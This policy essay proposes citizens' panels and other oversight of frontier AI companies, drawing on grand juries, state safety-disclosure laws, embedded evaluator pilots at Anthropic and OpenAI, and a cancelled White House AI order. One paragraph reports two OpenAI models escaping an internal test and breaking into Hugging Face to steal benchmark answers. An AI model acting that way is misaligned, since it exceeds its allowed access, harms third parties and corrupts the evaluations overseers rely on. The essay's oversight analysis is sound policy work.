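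Grand jurors have almost always agreed to indict. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases in 2010, and grand juries refused to indict in 11 of them. Those figures overstate how readily jurors agree, since many of the cases were minor and never went to a grand jury, and prosecutors drop weak cases before presenting them. But jurors usually hear only the prosecutor's side. No judge or defence lawyer is in the room during the prosecutor's presentation, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors needn't show jurors evidence that favours the suspect.

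Grand jurors can refuse to indict when they distrust the prosecutor. In 2025 prosecutors in Washington failed three times to get an indictment against Sydney Reid, whom they accused of assaulting an FBI agent during an immigration arrest. That December two Virginia grand juries refused, a week apart, to indict New York's attorney general, Letitia James, after a judge threw out an earlier indictment. The law had not changed since 2010, so the jurors were probably reacting to the government's conduct.

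Grand juries have a much harder time acting when the prosecutor doesn't want to. A Colorado grand jury spent more than two years on environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, a factory for nuclear weapons parts, and wanted to charge individuals. The prosecutor refused and in 1992 settled with Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, for $18.5 million. The jurors wrote their own report, but the judge released only an edited version.

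A secret panel that heard only from the developer would probably approve nearly everything. An outside evaluator should present the evidence, including any that favours the other side. The panel also needs its own lawyer and technical expert who can call witnesses, and it should be able to publish its conclusion without the evaluator's consent.

Each California county must have a grand jury every year, which can investigate local government in secret and publish a report. Elected officials must then respond to each finding within 60 days, and councils within 90. These grand juries have no authority over AI companies, but the state legislature could create a similar body with that authority.

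### What state laws disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The most useful provision here requires them to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential. From 2027, the public will get an anonymised annual report on incidents.

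New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois has gone further with a law that its governor signed in July 2026. According to MINT Research, the law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would bar new state duties of this kind.

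A reporting deadline starts only once the company knows what happened. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. California's definition of an incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it is also doubtful that the definition would cover a break-in that physically hurt nobody.

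Staff sometimes know about fast or secret decisions before outsiders do. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. Most other employees, and apparently outside evaluators, don't get this protection. An engineer who took confidential test results to a citizens' panel would take a considerable risk, because the law doesn't list a panel among the protected recipients. Legislators could add one with a small amendment.

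The five lawmakers who sponsored the three state laws don't think government is fast enough on its own. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the labs in September to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. They said the agreement would add to legislation, not replace it.

### Have the companies let evaluators in?

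Outside evaluators could give a panel information that no state report would contain. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. The comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

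More than 100 researchers and others soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to choose independent evaluators, use several organisations, let them publish, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. They also wanted evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other oversight bodies. A company or a law could make a citizens' panel one of those bodies.

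Anthropic has partly kept its promise. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

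According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The assessment began in August, before the new access, so later reports may contain more.

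OpenAI has not yet given evaluators the employee-like access that Altman pledged in September. In November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with selected models and evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether they can see anything more. They may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it.

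Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI examining internal deployment, among other things. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

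METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. So broader access looks feasible, at least for a short time.

The other big developers have promised less. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

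None of these arrangements gives the public information the company wants to keep secret. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, and can also take disputes about access to that committee. A citizens' panel could receive the same report under the same confidentiality terms.

### A model that speeds up its own developer's research

A developer could let a new model design and run experiments for its successor without telling anyone. Something close to this is already happening. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published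 this view on 5 November, 113 days later.

The ordinary routes do badly here:

- A promise to consult the public helps only if the company has promised to consult before internal deployment, and outsiders couldn't tell if it broke that promise.
- A director chosen by a panel would hear about the model if management told the board. A charter clause against weakening the safety framework would apply only if the framework covered internal use.
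- A duty to consult would bind a minister who doesn't know there is anything to consult about.
- Notice-and-comment could produce a rule on internal use, but probably a year too late for this model.
- A licence would work if it covered internal deployment and the agency could inspect the company. A contract could make government suppliers disclose such use.
- A veto over release would come after the model had done the work.
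- A ballot measure could create any of these powers under state law, but only for later models.

The four designs would work better together. The panel would first set a limit on how far AI may speed up research before extra safeguards apply. If an evaluator inside the company reported that the developer had passed this limit, the developer would have to stop using the model for that work for 14 days. Twelve panel members would read the evidence and decide whether the safeguards met the rule. If the company had hidden the model, a later review could recommend a fine.

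All of this works only if the evaluator sees the model and has a duty to report it. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case on the same risk, but METR had no power to stop anything.

### An order cancelled three hours before signing

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning without other officials' knowledge. Sacks purportedly passed on concerns from some in the industry that a voluntary review could harden into a licensing system and help China. Trump told reporters that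 he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

The cancelled order was mild. The leaked draft made its 90 days of testing voluntary and expressly ruled out a mandatory licence, although The Next Web had described the testing as mandatory. Twelve days after the planned ceremony, Trump signed the version with a 30-day window. Whether the calls caused the cut from 90 days to 30 is unknown.

No citizens' panel could have met in those three hours, and most of the routes would have failed even with more time. A company's promise or charter doesn't bind the president. A company could promise to publish what it tells officials about AI rules, but that wouldn't have covered a call from Sacks. Consultation duties and notice-and-comment rules apply to agencies, and the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the president. He also controls most of the conditions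 in federal contracts. A veto can only stop an action, so it couldn't have made anyone sign, and American voters have no national initiative. They could pass a state law on the same subject if Congress hadn't overridden it.

Secrecy would also limit later review. The public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get a sitting president's own records, and the Presidential Records Act keeps them closed for at least five years after the president leaves office. A panel could still ask officials and executives to testify, and publish the names of those who refused.

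Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that a stable policy has to come from Congress. A statute could make inaction harder. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for burying hazardous waste, and made burial illegal if the agency missed its deadlines. Congress could ask a citizens' panel to draft a review process for frontier models, then write that draft into law. The draft would take effect on a fixed date unless the government had adopted another process after public comment. If a president cancelled the signing ceremony for another process, the panel's version would take effect. The president might still refuse to enforce it, so the law would also have to give somebody the right to sue.
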